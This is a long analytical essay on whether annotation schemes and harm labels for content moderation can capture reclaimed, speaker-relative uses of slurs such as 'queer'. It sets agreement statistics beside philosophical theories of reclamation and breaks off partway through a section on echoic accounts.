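# Can annotation schemes capture the reclaimed and community-relative meanings of identity terms?

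## Reclaimed words, harm labels and what it would mean to capture them

In reclamation, members of a group targeted by a slur come to use it without derogation, often to express solidarity or pride. "Queer" is a familiar case, though it can still be used derogatorily. A lesbian might post "There's a new queer on the third floor" to her friends as good news, while a colleague who dislikes gay people might post the same sentence as an insult.

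Companies that run social media platforms or train AI models have to tell such posts apart, but there are too many for staff to read. So they ask people to label examples, then train or test software on the labels. An annotation scheme is everything that goes into producing those labels: the categories, the written guideline, the context annotators see, the annotators themselves and the rule for combining their answers.

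### Words and groups

A slur is a word that conventionally derogates people for belonging to a social group. Much of the insult comes from that convention. Popa-Wyatt (2020), in *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech*, lists several odd properties of slurs, including that they offend regardless of what the speaker intends or believes. If "lesbian" replaced "queer" in the colleague's post, most of the insult would disappear, although the colleague's opinions would be the same.

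An identity term is any word that names a social group, whether neutral, disputed or a slur. "Queer" is arguably all three. *Reclamation and the Epistemic Objectionability of Slurs* (Valtonen, 2025) describes it as a word that went from negative to positive and is now neutral. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) still includes it in its list of slurs, but notes that earlier research ranked it among the LGBTQ+ slurs least likely to offend. Some people do take offence at it, especially when the speaker is not queer.

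Definitions of reclamation differ in a way that matters for labelling. Lo Guercio and Carranza (2025), in *A metapragmatic stereotype based account of reclamation*, define it as a process in which the target group starts using a slur to express a positive attitude. Cepollaro and Zeman (2020), in *The Challenge from Non-Derogatory Uses of Slurs*, speak instead of particular occasions on which someone, typically a member of the target group, uses the slur without derogation. A process belongs to the history of a word and may take decades, while an occasion belongs to one post, and annotators label posts. So the fact that "queer" is a reclaimed word does not settle whether the colleague's use of it is a reclaimed use. (Philosophers also disagree about whether a reclaimed word gains a second meaning or keeps the old one under a new kind of use.)

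The in-group is the people a term names, and the out-group is everyone else. Dorn and colleagues define a slur's in-group by the slur's neutral counterpart, so if the neutral counterpart of the f-word is "gay man", its in-group is gay men. The in-group of "queer" is harder to define because the word covers a loose and shifting set of people. Of the six transgender and non-binary annotators Dorn and colleagues recruited, four answered a survey about which of the slurs they identified with. All four chose "queer", but only two chose the f-word. A person can evidently belong to one slur's in-group and not another's, even when both slurs are associated with the same broad community.

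The third-floor sentence conveys different things depending on who posts it, so its meaning is speaker-relative. Meaning can also be community-relative, when it depends on whose usage one takes as the standard. An older gay man who remembers "queer" as a playground insult may wince at the lesbian's post even though he knows she wrote it. Cepollaro and Zeman summarise the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's work on such words, where speakers of the same language disagree about whether a word is a slur. In her account, people who see no slur are not always ignorant or naïve, because they may be following a different variant of the language.

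### Speaker, audience, annotator

Much of the confusion about reclaimed words comes from failing to distinguish the speaker, the audience and the annotator. The speaker uses the word, the audience is whoever it reaches, and the annotator labels it later, usually without knowing either of them.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word and asked members of the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label them. Their instructions distinguish "derogatory", which is about the writer of the post, from "offensive", which is about its effect on the reader, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The lesbian's post is not derogatory, but it may offend a friend of a friend who sees it. The colleague's post is derogatory even if everyone who reads it laughs.

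A subtler mistake is to confuse the annotator with the speaker. Hiring lesbian annotators provides better-informed readers but no information about who wrote the post. An annotator who sees only the eight words has to imagine an author, and two equally knowledgeable annotators may imagine different ones. The annotators in this study did not see a profile picture, a follower network or reactions to the post. The researchers therefore asked them twice whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once if the author was in-group and once if the author was out-group.

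An annotator may also read a post differently from its audience, because friends share background that the annotator may lack. One tweet in the collection joked about people wanting "a lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, while another found it nonsensical, and they gave the context of the slur opposite labels. An annotator's own reaction can't stand in for the audience's either. Chance and colleagues asked people to answer from their own experience and not as representatives of their communities, which makes the answers honest but limits them to individual reactions rather than how the in-group reads a post.

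### How a harm label comes about

A harm label marks a post as harmful or not harmful, though some schemes use "hateful" or "toxic" instead. Annotators assign it by following a guideline. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators nine criteria that make a post harmful if an out-group member wrote it, including using a slur pejoratively and negatively stereotyping a minority. Two more criteria apply to any author: causing another person reasonable fear of injury, and defending an oppressive system. Other teams start from a platform's rules. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a codebook that turns a platform's policy into decision rules with examples.

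Annotators then apply the guideline. In the hate speech study just mentioned, the researchers slipped four known positive examples into each batch of tweets and sent back the whole batch if the annotator missed them. This check catches inattention, but it can't detect when an attentive annotator has pictured the wrong speaker.

Next, someone combines the annotators' answers, for example by majority vote. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online abuse against women in Africa and the Levant, two women labelled the posts in each language and an expert settled their disagreements. Combining the answers usually leaves one label per post. Engineers then use thousands of labelled posts to train a classifier, a program that scores new posts, and whoever runs it picks the score above which a post counts as harmful.

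*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes a change in that last step, from trained classifiers, such as Google's now deprecated Perspective API, to language models that read a written policy and apply it directly. These models are still evaluated against human labels, and by that measure none of the systems Chance and Chang audited reliably matched community judgment of reclaimed slurs.

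In preference data, by contrast, an annotator compares two or more replies from a language model and records which one is better. Suppose a user asks for a birthday card for "my queer friend". One reply keeps the word, the other replaces it with "LGBTQ+", and the annotator picks the second. The annotator may have disliked the word or just preferred the rhyme, and nobody asked whether "queer" is harmful here. Any judgment about the word is recorded only as part of a judgment about the whole reply. A reward model learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the kind of reply people picked, and developers use those scores to train another model. The speaker is also different, since a model with no group membership of its own writes the card.

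Preference data also tend to have few annotators per item. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) re-annotated a set of preference judgments that each came from a single annotator, and the new choices matched the old ones 59% of the time.

### What kappa and alpha measure

Two annotators who label at random will still agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

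On a chance-corrected measure of agreement, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators each label the same 100 posts and agree on 80 of them, how far that 80% exceeds chance depends on how often each annotator uses each label.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "harmful" | 40 | 0 |
| Both choose "not harmful" | 40 | 80 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
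| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the balanced set, each annotator marks half the posts harmful. By chance they would both choose "harmful" on a quarter of the posts and "not harmful" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. In the lopsided set, each marks only ten posts harmful, and never the same ones. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, slightly above their actual agreement of 0.80, so kappa is negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the kappa paradox. It matters for reclaimed words because a collection of friendly in-group posts will almost inevitably be lopsided.

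Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). For the balanced set, that is 1 − (0.20 / 0.50), which is again 0.60. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. Chance and colleagues needed both because they had six to nine annotators per word and were missing nearly 12% of the required answers for the b-word.

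Published agreement values for reclaimed slurs differ widely. Dorn and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 when annotators assume an in-group author and 0.60 when they assume an out-group one, while no alpha in the study by Chance and colleagues exceeds 0.33. Most of the criteria in Dorn and colleagues' guideline cannot apply to an in-group author, which makes annotators more likely to give the same answer, so these figures are not enough to conclude that queer annotators agree and the others do not. The kappa of 0.80 is also hard to reconcile with the unweighted formula. Raw agreement for in-group authors was 83%, so chance agreement would have to be about 15%, but even three equally popular answers (harmful, not harmful, uncertain) would give a third. A weighted kappa, which treats "uncertain" against "harmful" as a smaller disagreement than "not harmful" against "harmful", could explain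 the discrepancy, but it would not be comparable with an unweighted figure.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much detailed rules can raise agreement between annotators. In its experiment, three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. Kappa was 0.78 in the group given detailed rules, 0.20 in the group asked for its personal feelings about what was hateful, and 0.15 in the group given only a short definition.

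High agreement therefore shows that annotators applied the same rule, but not whether the rule was a good one. A guideline under which every post containing "queer" is harmful would produce a kappa of 1 on a mixed set of posts, and it would mark both the lesbian's use of the word and her colleague's as harmful. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it can come from unclear tasks, several valid interpretations or inconsistent annotators (*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, 2025). *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends comparing agreement values between similar set-ups rather than judging them against a fixed threshold, which seems right here.

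### Three tests for capturing a meaning

"Capture" needs a definition that a scheme could fail. For speaker-relative meaning, three tests will do.

The format test requires a scheme to allow different labels for the same sentence when the speakers differ. Dorn and colleagues' data set passes because every post has one harm label for an in-group author and another for an out-group author. Annotators marked 15.5% of posts harmful assuming an in-group author and 82.4% assuming an out-group author. A scheme can also pass by labelling each use separately and recording where it occurred. *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022) uses 40,000 Reddit comments, with labels that distinguish derogatory from appropriative uses of a slur and the name of the forum where each comment appeared. Perspective API fails because it gives a text the same score regardless of who wrote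 it.

The consistency test requires people who know the usage to give those labels consistently. Kappa and alpha measure their agreement, but the result depends on who counts as knowing the usage. If younger lesbians all accept the third-floor sentence from a friend and older ones all reject it, agreement across the whole group will be poor even though each generation is consistent. A scheme may fail this test because it told annotators too little, or because the community has no single reading. In the second case, a confident label would be wrong however the designers arrived at it.

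**The survival test** requires the difference to remain after the labels are combined and a classifier is trained on them. If a training set contains the third-floor sentence 40 times, 30 of those might come from friends and be labelled "not harmful", and 10 from hostile colleagues and be labelled "harmful". The annotators knew who was speaking, but the file given to the classifier contains only text. The speaker has become hidden context, meaning something that affected the annotators' answers but that the model never receives. A classifier trained in the usual way does best by predicting the proportion of harmful labels, 0.25, for both the lesbian's post and her colleague's. With a cut-off of 0.5, the colleague's insult stays up. If the proportions were reversed, the score would be 0.75 and both posts would come down. The classifier treats every use of the sentence like the more common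 use in the data, a majority default, even though every annotator gave the right answer.

### What a designer has to decide

A scheme that could pass all three tests requires a series of decisions, and the early ones limit what the later ones can repair.

1. What makes a use reclaimed: a second meaning of the word, or the old meaning put to a different use.
2. Which words, communities and generations the answer covers. What holds for "queer" among friends in their twenties may not hold for the n-word, or for people in their sixties.
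3. What the guideline tells annotators to do with a reclaimed use, and whether it asks for their own view or for the application of a rule.
4. How much annotators and models learn about the speaker, and what they should assume when nobody knows.
5. Who annotates, and whether belonging to the in-group is enough to qualify.
6. How several answers become one label or one reward, or whether they should stay separate.
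7. What preference data record about the person speaking and the person judging.
8. Which posts, speakers and measures to use in checking that the finished system treats the lesbian and her colleague differently.

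## Theories on which a reclaimed word has a second meaning

When the lesbian and her colleague each post "There's a new queer on the third floor", they may be using "queer" in two senses, as two people might use "bank" for a lender and for the side of a river. An annotator would then have to work out which sense each of them has in mind. Many philosophers think something like this happens in reclamation, but they then have to explain why not everyone can use the friendly sense. Their explanations differ in what an annotator would have to know.

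### How a slur can carry derogation

The friendly sense departs from an older, derogatory one. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, calls a theory of slurs content-based if it makes derogation part of the slur's conventional meaning. She distinguishes four kinds. On all four, the colleague's post is about a gay newcomer (taking "gay" as the slur's neutral counterpart here) and insults gay people, but the theories place the insult in different parts of the slur's meaning.

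| Where the derogation is | What the colleague asserts | What else the colleague conveys | A parallel without slurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth conditions | Someone new is gay and deserves contempt for it | Nothing more is needed | To call a killing "murder" is to assert that it was wrongful |
| Presupposition | Someone new is gay | Takes for granted that gay people deserve contempt | "Andy quit smoking" takes for granted that Andy smoked |
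| Conventional implicature | Someone new is gay | Adds, by the choice of word, that gay people deserve contempt | "Poor but honest" adds that the combination is unusual |
| Expressive content | Someone new is gay | Vents contempt without describing anything | Booing |

Negation is one way to test these theories. Suppose a neighbour replies, "No, there isn't a new queer on the third floor." If the contempt were part of what the colleague asserted, denying the assertion should remove it, but the reply is about as insulting as the original. Anderson and Lepore (2011) use this argument against truth-conditional theories in *Slurring Words*. They think slurs offend because they are prohibited words, whatever their content. Hom (2025), who defends a truth-conditional theory, replies in *Inflammatory Content* that even a negated sentence makes hearers sort people into a contemptuous category and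 suggests that the speaker finds the category appropriate.

The presupposition account of slurs has trouble with reported speech. Someone can report Frank's remark that John has stopped beating his wife, and then add without contradiction that John never beat her. But Anderson and Lepore point out that a person who uses a slur to report someone else's remark commits a fresh offence, even if the original speaker used a neutral word.

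The choice between the four theories matters less for labelling than what they have in common. An annotator who looks only for hostile claims about gay people will not flag the colleague's post, because on three of the four theories the colleague has claimed only that somebody gay has moved in. The word itself conveys the insult, so the annotator has to decide which sense of it the colleague is using.

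### Pride reclamation and insular reclamation

Ritchie quotes six theorists who describe reclamation as a change of meaning, and on most content-based accounts the word gains a second sense alongside the first. A reclaimed slur is presumably polysemous, like "bottle", which is one word with several meanings, rather than strictly ambiguous, like "bank", which is two words that look and sound alike, though little in the debate depends on this distinction. Sometimes the new sense replaces the old one altogether, as with "Whig", which began as an insult, but the difficult cases are words with both senses in use.

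The philosopher Robin Jeshion presents a detailed polysemy view in *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020). As described in *Slur Reclamation* (Jusińska, 2021), her view divides reclamation into four stages. A word starts out with its old conventions. Some speakers then use it in a new way, whether or not they intend to change it. Others imitate them. Eventually the new use becomes a convention, which may replace the old one or exist beside it, often for a long time.

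Jeshion argues that words are reclaimed in two main ways. In pride reclamation, members of the group use the word openly while showing pride in who they are, and present it to everyone as a suitable name for the group. Her examples are "queer" and "Black". In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and do not present it to outsiders as a name for the group. Her examples are the n-word and the b-word. Early acts of pride reclamation tend to be sincere, whereas early insular uses tend to be ironic, like the mock insults that friends exchange.

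The distinction explains why outsiders may use some reclaimed words and not others. When people publicly adopt a word as their own label, they tacitly authorise everyone else to call them by it. They give no such permission when they use a word to express solidarity over shared discrimination, because outsiders have not shared in it.

To label a pride-reclaimed word, an annotator mainly needs to know which sense the speaker is using. A straight manager who announces a "queer book club" is using the reclaimed sense of "queer", and his not being queer is at most weak evidence against that reading. For an insular-reclaimed word, the annotator also needs to know whether the speaker belongs to the group. The guideline's writer would have to sort the words into the two types before labelling began.

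That sorting could be harder than Jeshion's examples suggest. Jusińska objects that the activists who reclaimed "queer" were not just offering the public a nicer name for themselves. A flyer at the 1990 Gay Pride Parade in New York, headed "Queers Read This" and produced in part by members of Queer Nation, told readers that straight people were their enemy. The wider public later took up "queer" as a synonym for "gay" or as an umbrella term, and both uses are much tamer than what the activists meant. A single label for "the reclaimed sense" would group all three meanings together.

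Jeshion's classification also doesn't match the annotators' task, because it sorts words and they label individual uses. A woman who greets her friends with "Hello, queers" is using a pride-reclaimed word in a rather insular way. A guideline that treated "queer" as open to everyone would not help annotators label the same greeting when a stranger shouts it at the group.

### The objection from "bank"

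Anderson and Lepore's objection applies to any theory on which reclamation adds a second sense. Any English speaker can use "bank" to mean a lender or the side of a river, whatever group they belong to. If the n-word also has two senses, any English speaker should be able to use the friendly one, and plainly that isn't so. As Anderson and Lepore write, in a sentence Ritchie quotes, "Ambiguity fails to explain why non-members cannot utilize a second sense."

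The argument has two premises: any competent speaker can use a word in any of its senses, and most people outside the group cannot use a reclaimed slur in its reclaimed sense. If both are true, a second sense can't fully explain reclamation, though it could be part of the explanation.

A recent version of the objection is harder to answer. Hom describes how Una Stojnić and Ernest Lepore, in *Inflammatory Language* (2025), ask why outsiders find it virtually impossible to remove doubt about their attitudes, however favourable the context. Someone who confuses a listener by saying "bank" can add "the river kind", but a white man who uses the n-word and adds "the friendly kind" has probably made things worse.

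Hom rejects the argument as a case against content-based theories in general, because they don't have to explain reclamation by ambiguity. But he worries that explaining it that way risks making reclamation vacuous, presumably because using a friendly word that merely looks and sounds like the slur does nothing to the slur.

The objection matters for annotation because sense labelling normally needs only text. Given "She sat on the bank and fed the ducks", an annotator can choose the right sense without knowing who wrote it. If reclaimed slurs worked the same way, a careful reader, and perhaps a classifier, could label them from the words alone. Anderson and Lepore argue that something besides the senses a slur has restricts who can use it in its reclaimed sense. The theories below are attempts to explain what that is.

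### Ritchie's hidden "we"

Ritchie builds the restriction into the second sense by proposing that the reclaimed sense of a slur contains a "we" whose content depends on who is speaking. If a woman says "We are less likely to contract the disease than men are", she can mean that women are less likely to contract it. A man can't mean that by the same sentence, because "we" has to include the speaker.

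Her example is "I'm going out with my b-words tonight". She explains it using a conventional implicature theory, although she thinks any content-based theory could adopt the same idea. In both senses of the word, the speaker asserts that she is going out with her women tonight. In the old sense, she also implies that they are despicable or lesser for being women. In the reclaimed sense, she instead implies, "We women are laudable for being women."

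The phrase "we women" has two conditions: the speaker must belong to the group, and the group must consist of women. A woman meets both. A man who says the sentence, meaning to be friendly, fails the first. Hearers will find his remark defective or think he is using the old sense, which is roughly what happens in real life.

Ritchie chooses "we" over "I" because a woman who currently thinks poorly of herself can still use the b-word to say something warm about women, and she would contradict herself if the word implied "I am laudable". With "we" there is no contradiction, because she is generalising about a group she belongs to, and generalisations allow exceptions. A woman can likewise say that "we" earn less than men while adding that nobody at her own firm earns more than she does.

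Belonging to the group lets a speaker use a word in its reclaimed sense but doesn't require her to. Women, for example, can also use the b-word as an insult. On Ritchie's account, which sense a speaker means depends on the same things as it does for an ambiguous word like "bank", such as tone, topic and how well the people talking know each other.

In this simple form, the theory suits a scheme with a yes/no field for whether the speaker belongs to the group. Annotators can rule out the reclaimed sense for non-members, but for members they still have to choose the sense from the rest of the post. Dorn and colleagues' data set is close to this scheme, since it gives each post one harm label assuming an in-group author and another assuming an out-group author. Their annotators still marked some posts harmful when assuming an in-group author, which fits a theory on which members can use either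 sense.

The field would have to be specific to each word, since some of those annotators identified with "queer" but not with the f-word. A single entry reading "LGBTQ+: yes" would count them as in-group members for both words, though they might not see themselves that way for the f-word.

Exceptions cause more trouble. Ritchie accepts that an outsider may occasionally have insider status. She cites the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who thinks some friendships between a Black person and a white person entitle the white friend to use the n-word within that friendship. She offers two ways to handle such cases, and the two would produce different labels.

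One option is to count the white friend as a member of the group for that conversation. Annotators would then have to fill in the membership field for each conversation, because an entry copied from a user profile would be wrong for some of that person's posts. Another option is to say that he literally uses the slur in its old sense, but nobody present minds because they all know he means to show solidarity. An annotator would then have to record that the use was derogatory in its literal content but did not offend its audience, and a scheme with only one harm label could not represent both.

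### Cepollaro and the speaker's standing

Cepollaro (2017), in *Let's Not Worry about the Reclamation Worry*, thinks the hidden "we" is unnecessary, because some ordinary words are already exceptions to the rule that anyone may use any sense of a word. In Italian, "lei" can mean "she", but it is also the formal way to say "you". "Lei gradisce del tè?" can therefore mean "Would she like some tea?" or "Would you like some tea?". A woman talking to her brother can't normally use it to offer him tea, because they aren't on formal terms, and he will wonder who "she" is. The formal sense works only if both the speaker and the hearer see their relationship as formal. The French "vous" is similar, since it is both the plural "you" and the formal singular.

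This example answers Anderson and Lepore's first premise, since it shows that a word can have two senses without both being open to every speaker on every occasion. It is less clearly an argument against Ritchie. Formality is arguably part of the meaning of the polite "lei". If so, the social restriction comes from a rule of the language, and Ritchie's "we" is an attempt to state a comparable rule for slurs. The restrictions also differ in scope. The woman who can't say the formal "lei" to her brother can say it to her bank manager, while an outsider is barred from using the friendly n-word almost everywhere.

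Cepollaro proposes that what matters is whether the audience accepts that the speaker genuinely rejects the old contempt and feels warmly towards the group. She calls the standing a speaker needs for this "authoritativeness". Belonging to the group is one of the safest ways to have it, but a speaker's experiences and known opinions also count.

She illustrates it with three gay men. John has spent his life campaigning against homophobia. Peter has told very few people that he is gay, never goes to Pride and avoids discussing gay rights. Bob, a close friend of both, hears each of them on separate occasions use the f-word about a mutual friend. Cepollaro's intuition is that Bob will take John's use as reclaimed without hesitation but feel uneasy about Peter's. John and Peter are both gay, so membership can't explain the difference.

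The case is weaker against Ritchie than it first looks, because her theory lets members use either sense. Bob can go by John's record, but may be less sure which sense Peter intends. Cepollaro also relies on intuition here, not an experiment. It makes little difference to an annotator who is right, because on either account a "yes" in the membership field doesn't settle how to interpret Peter's remark.

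Outsiders' use of these words provides better evidence. A straight scholar can talk about "Queer Studies" without thinking of herself as part of any "we", although Ritchie sets "queer" aside because she thinks anyone can now use its reclaimed sense. Cepollaro notes that gay men can sometimes use the b-word in a friendly way, while men in general can't. Hom passes on a report that some Latino speakers successfully use the reclaimed n-word among African Americans, and suggests this works because they commonly experience the bigotry associated with the word. *Who Reclaims Slurs?* (2022) also presents cases where outsiders successfully reclaim slurs, and concludes that the restriction to the in-group is only approximate.

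However, good intentions are not enough. Cepollaro describes a scene from the television series *Treme* in which a white man who identifies with the Black community of New Orleans says the n-word in a bar with Black customers. He gets punched, even though he is explicitly quoting a Black acquaintance.

Cepollaro's main argument against Ritchie is that the hidden "we" is unnecessary. To explain the exceptions, Ritchie has to bring in insider status, which depends on how other people see the speaker and what they take him to intend. Cepollaro argues that these factors explain the ordinary cases too, without the "we". I would add that this argument doesn't show the "we" to be false.

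The disagreement shows up clearly in what a yes/no membership field can record.

| Use | Member? | Reclaimed sense on Ritchie's simple view | Reclaimed use on Cepollaro's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| John uses the f-word and Bob hears | Yes | Available | Bob accepts it |
| Peter uses the f-word and Bob hears | Yes | Available | Bob has doubts |
| A white man uses the n-word with a Black friend who has told him he may | No | Unavailable | The friend may well accept it |
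| The same man uses it among Black strangers | No | Unavailable | They probably won't accept it |

The field is "yes" for both John and Peter, and "no" for the white man in both kinds of company. It therefore fits Ritchie's simple view but records none of the differences that matter to Cepollaro. Adding more identity categories wouldn't help, because the white man's identity is the same on both occasions.

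To apply Cepollaro's view, an annotator would have to know who the audience was, what they knew about the speaker and preferably how they reacted. Chance and colleagues' annotators could not see this information. Even with it, there may be no single correct label for a public post. John's friends know about his campaigning, but a stranger who finds his post through a search does not, so his standing with them differs.

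Cepollaro's view also makes it harder to keep "derogatory" and "offensive" apart. If the audience's acceptance helps to determine whether a use is reclaimed, an annotator can't decide what the speaker did without considering how people took it. The standard also changes over time. Cepollaro thinks a speaker needs less authoritativeness the more a slur is reclaimed, so a guideline for "queer" written in 1990 would be far too strict today.

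### Permission from the group

Valtonen answers Anderson and Lepore differently, arguing that the in-group has the authority to grant or deny access to the second sense. Outsiders can sometimes use the word in that sense, but only because the group lets them. This seems close to Cepollaro's view, but the two differ over the white man and his Black friend. Cepollaro holds that the friend's acceptance may be enough within their friendship, while for Valtonen that depends on whether one friend can exercise an authority that belongs to the group.

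An annotator following Valtonen would need to know whether the group has opened the word to outsiders. This is easier to put in a guideline than a speaker's standing, because one entry per word might be enough. But groups seldom decide such things together. If older and younger lesbians disagree about who may say "queer", the guideline's author has to choose between them.

Valtonen also differs on what the second sense contains. He thinks a word's meaning consists of rules for drawing inferences with it. An introduction rule specifies when a speaker may apply the word, and an elimination rule specifies what follows from applying it. For "Boche", an old slur for Germans, the introduction rule is that if Hans is German, Hans is a Boche. The elimination rule is that if Hans is a Boche, he is German and Germans are typically cruel. Anyone who follows both rules therefore infers that Germans are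 typically cruel from the fact that Hans is German, without any evidence of cruelty.

Reclamation removes the extra conclusion. Valtonen's example is the Finnish activist Raisa Omaheimo, who wants to reclaim "fat":

- **Introduction rule, before and after:** if someone has more body fat than average, that person is fat.
- **Elimination rule before reclamation:** if someone is fat, that person has more body fat than average, and fat people are typically stupid and lazy.
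- **Elimination rule after reclamation:** if someone is fat, that person has more body fat than average.

Valtonen's reclaimed sense is therefore neutral, whereas Ritchie's praises the group. Valtonen accepts that speakers often replace contempt with pride when they apply a slur to themselves. But he opposes replacing a bad stereotype with a flattering one, because the word would still let people draw conclusions without evidence. He adds that flattering stereotypes can be a burden, as when people expect an Asian student to excel at maths.

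If a guideline defines reclaimed use by pride or affection, annotators may reject "I'm fat, so I booked the wider seat", which is a reclaimed use on Valtonen's account. To apply that account, they would have to ask whether the speaker is relying on the stereotype, so they would need to know what the stereotype is.

Jeshion's objection to stereotype theories is that people can use a slur competently without knowing any particular stereotype about its target. Valtonen replies that partial knowledge is enough, just as someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can truthfully report that two friends play it in the park. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but annotators may need to know more. An annotator with only partial knowledge can recognise open hostility, yet may not notice when a speaker has kept the stereotype and changed only the tone.

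### Custom as the restriction

Lo Guercio and Carranza also argue that a content-based theory can survive the objection, but they look for the missing restriction in the sociolinguistic side of slurs. Their account relies on metapragmatic stereotypes, which is linguistic anthropologists' term for a community's shared beliefs about what sort of person uses an expression, and in what company. In Britain, for instance, many people associate "mate" with informal talk between men. A judge who calls a defendant "mate" sounds odd, although the word's dictionary meaning doesn't exclude judges.

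On this kind of account, the reclaimed sense need not refer to the speaker. Hearers associate the friendly use with members of the group, and that association makes an outsider's attempt at it fail. The account therefore doesn't need Ritchie's hidden pronoun. It also explains why the restriction on outsiders is so stable, since an individual speaker's good intentions can't change a community's expectations.

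An annotator would need to know what people in a community believe about who uses the word this way. A membership field would work reasonably well for posts from communities that associate the friendly use only with the group, but it would work badly, and could mislead, for posts from communities that have come to expect it from close friends or neighbours too.

### Whether the two senses stay separate

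A scheme that makes annotators choose between a derogatory and a reclaimed sense assumes that the reclaimed sense carries none of the derogatory one. *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, a conference talk on how people process reclaimed slurs as they take in a sentence, reports that reclamation greatly weakens a slur's pejorative force but does not erase it. This is compatible with the two-sense view, because readers of ordinary ambiguous words can also briefly activate the sense they don't need. But it suggests that an in-group reader may understand a friendly use and still feel some of the sting.

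Zeman (2026), in *Forms of Reclamation and Semantic Content*, distinguishes reclamation that preserves a slur's derogatory content from reclamation that loses it, and argues that the polysemy view has difficulty accounting for both. For example, a protester might call herself queer to defy the people who used the word as an insult. She isn't derogating anyone for being queer, but her defiance depends on the audience hearing the old insult. An annotator who had to pick one sense would leave out either the insult or her reclamation of it.

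## Theories on which the word keeps its meaning but is used differently

"Queer" may mean the same thing when a defiant protester says it as when a bigot does, even though they use it differently. If so, the lesbian and her colleague post the same sentence with the same meaning, and an annotator who tries to choose between two senses of "queer" is asking the wrong question. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what the annotator should ask instead.

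### Words under a ban

Anderson and Lepore defend prohibitionism, the theory that a slur means no more than its neutral counterpart but that the relevant authorities have prohibited it. On this view, anyone who uses the slur breaks the prohibition, and the offence is greater when the prohibition is stricter. A reclaimed slur would then be one whose prohibition exempts members of the group it targets.

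The theory explains quotation well. A quoted word normally doesn't contribute its meaning, so "'Italian' has seven letters" conveys nothing about Italians. The same remark about a slur can still offend, which makes sense if the ban covers quoting too. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, add an argument using "mudblood", a slur from the Harry Potter books. "John stopped smoking, but he never used to smoke" is incoherent, whereas "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" is coherent but still offends. They conclude that the offence can't be part of the word's meaning, because speakers can coherently deny any contempt that a philosopher might include in that meaning.

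But Lepore no longer thinks that prohibition explains the sting either. He and Stojnić describe an instructor who told a class that Mandarin speakers often use their word for "that" as a filler, and then said the word, which sounds like the n-word. This caused outrage even though he had announced which Mandarin word he was about to say, and the word was not a prohibited one. Stojnić and Lepore therefore attribute the sting to certain spoken and written forms, which carry bad associations because of their history.

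This matters for reclamation because the n-word is commonly pronounced and spelled both with and without the final "r", and members of the group argue about which form, if either, they can reclaim. If the associations belong to forms, the two can differ in how much they hurt, and a team that standardizes the spelling before labelling would delete evidence. Annotators would still need information about the speaker, since Stojnić and Lepore regard both forms as plainly offensive when outsiders use them.

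Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, asks why an outsider can cause hurt by saying a reclaimed word exactly as a member does. She reasons that the difference must lie in what hearers know about the speaker. She drops the prohibition from Anderson and Lepore's theory but keeps its claim that a slur is a word with a certain history, typically a name that others imposed on the group in a context of oppression. That history explains why the word hurts, but Antony says that reclaimed uses need separate treatment. Jeshion (2025), by contrast, places the sting in a slur's meaning and defends this theory against a version of Stojnić and Lepore's criticisms.

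Prohibitionism would be convenient for labelling because a guideline would need only a list of banned words and a list of who is exempt from each ban. But a gay man who uses the f-word to humiliate another gay man would also be exempt, and the theory gives an annotator no way to distinguish him from a gay man who greets a friend with the word.

### Calling and addressing

Anderson later developed an account of friendly uses in *Calling, Addressing, and Appropriation* (2018). He uses the linguist Geneva Smitherman's distinction between calling someone the n-word and addressing someone by it. Popa-Wyatt's *Reclamation* explains that calling presents a person as contemptible, while addressing presents them as worthy of praise or recognition. On this account, speakers perform different acts with the same word.

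Membership in the right community of practice entitles a speaker to address people this way. Jusińska quotes the standard definition from the linguists Penelope Eckert and Sally McConnell-Ginet, who describe a community of practice as people who come together around a shared endeavour and, in doing so, develop common ways of talking, beliefs, values and power relations. A gay choir would be a community of practice, but gay men in general would not.

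A profile that lists someone as gay therefore doesn't show whether they take part in the relevant practice, which matters most on Anderson's account. The name of the forum where a post appeared may be better evidence, because people who post there regularly are taking part in a practice. An annotator would also need to know whom the word describes. The lesbian's post is about a newcomer who may never have met her friends, so she is presenting an outsider to them as someone worth welcoming.

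It is unclear whether sharing a community's practices is enough to let a person use a reclaimed slur as its members do. Suppose a straight pianist has accompanied a gay choir for ten years. If taking part is enough, he can greet the tenors with a slur as they greet each other. If he must also be gay, shared practice explains only part of the restriction on who can use the slur this way, and the annotation scheme needs one field for the speaker's participation and another for his group identity.

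### Echoing the bigot

The philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014 that people who reclaim a slur are echoing bigots. Her account, which Jusińska summarises at length, draws on Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory of communication. In their terms, a speaker echoes a thought when she represents somebody else's thought and shows her own attitude to it. The echo is ironic if she rejects that thought. For example, if a friend promised sunshine and it is pouring, a speaker who says "Lovely weather" is echoing the promise and making fun of it.

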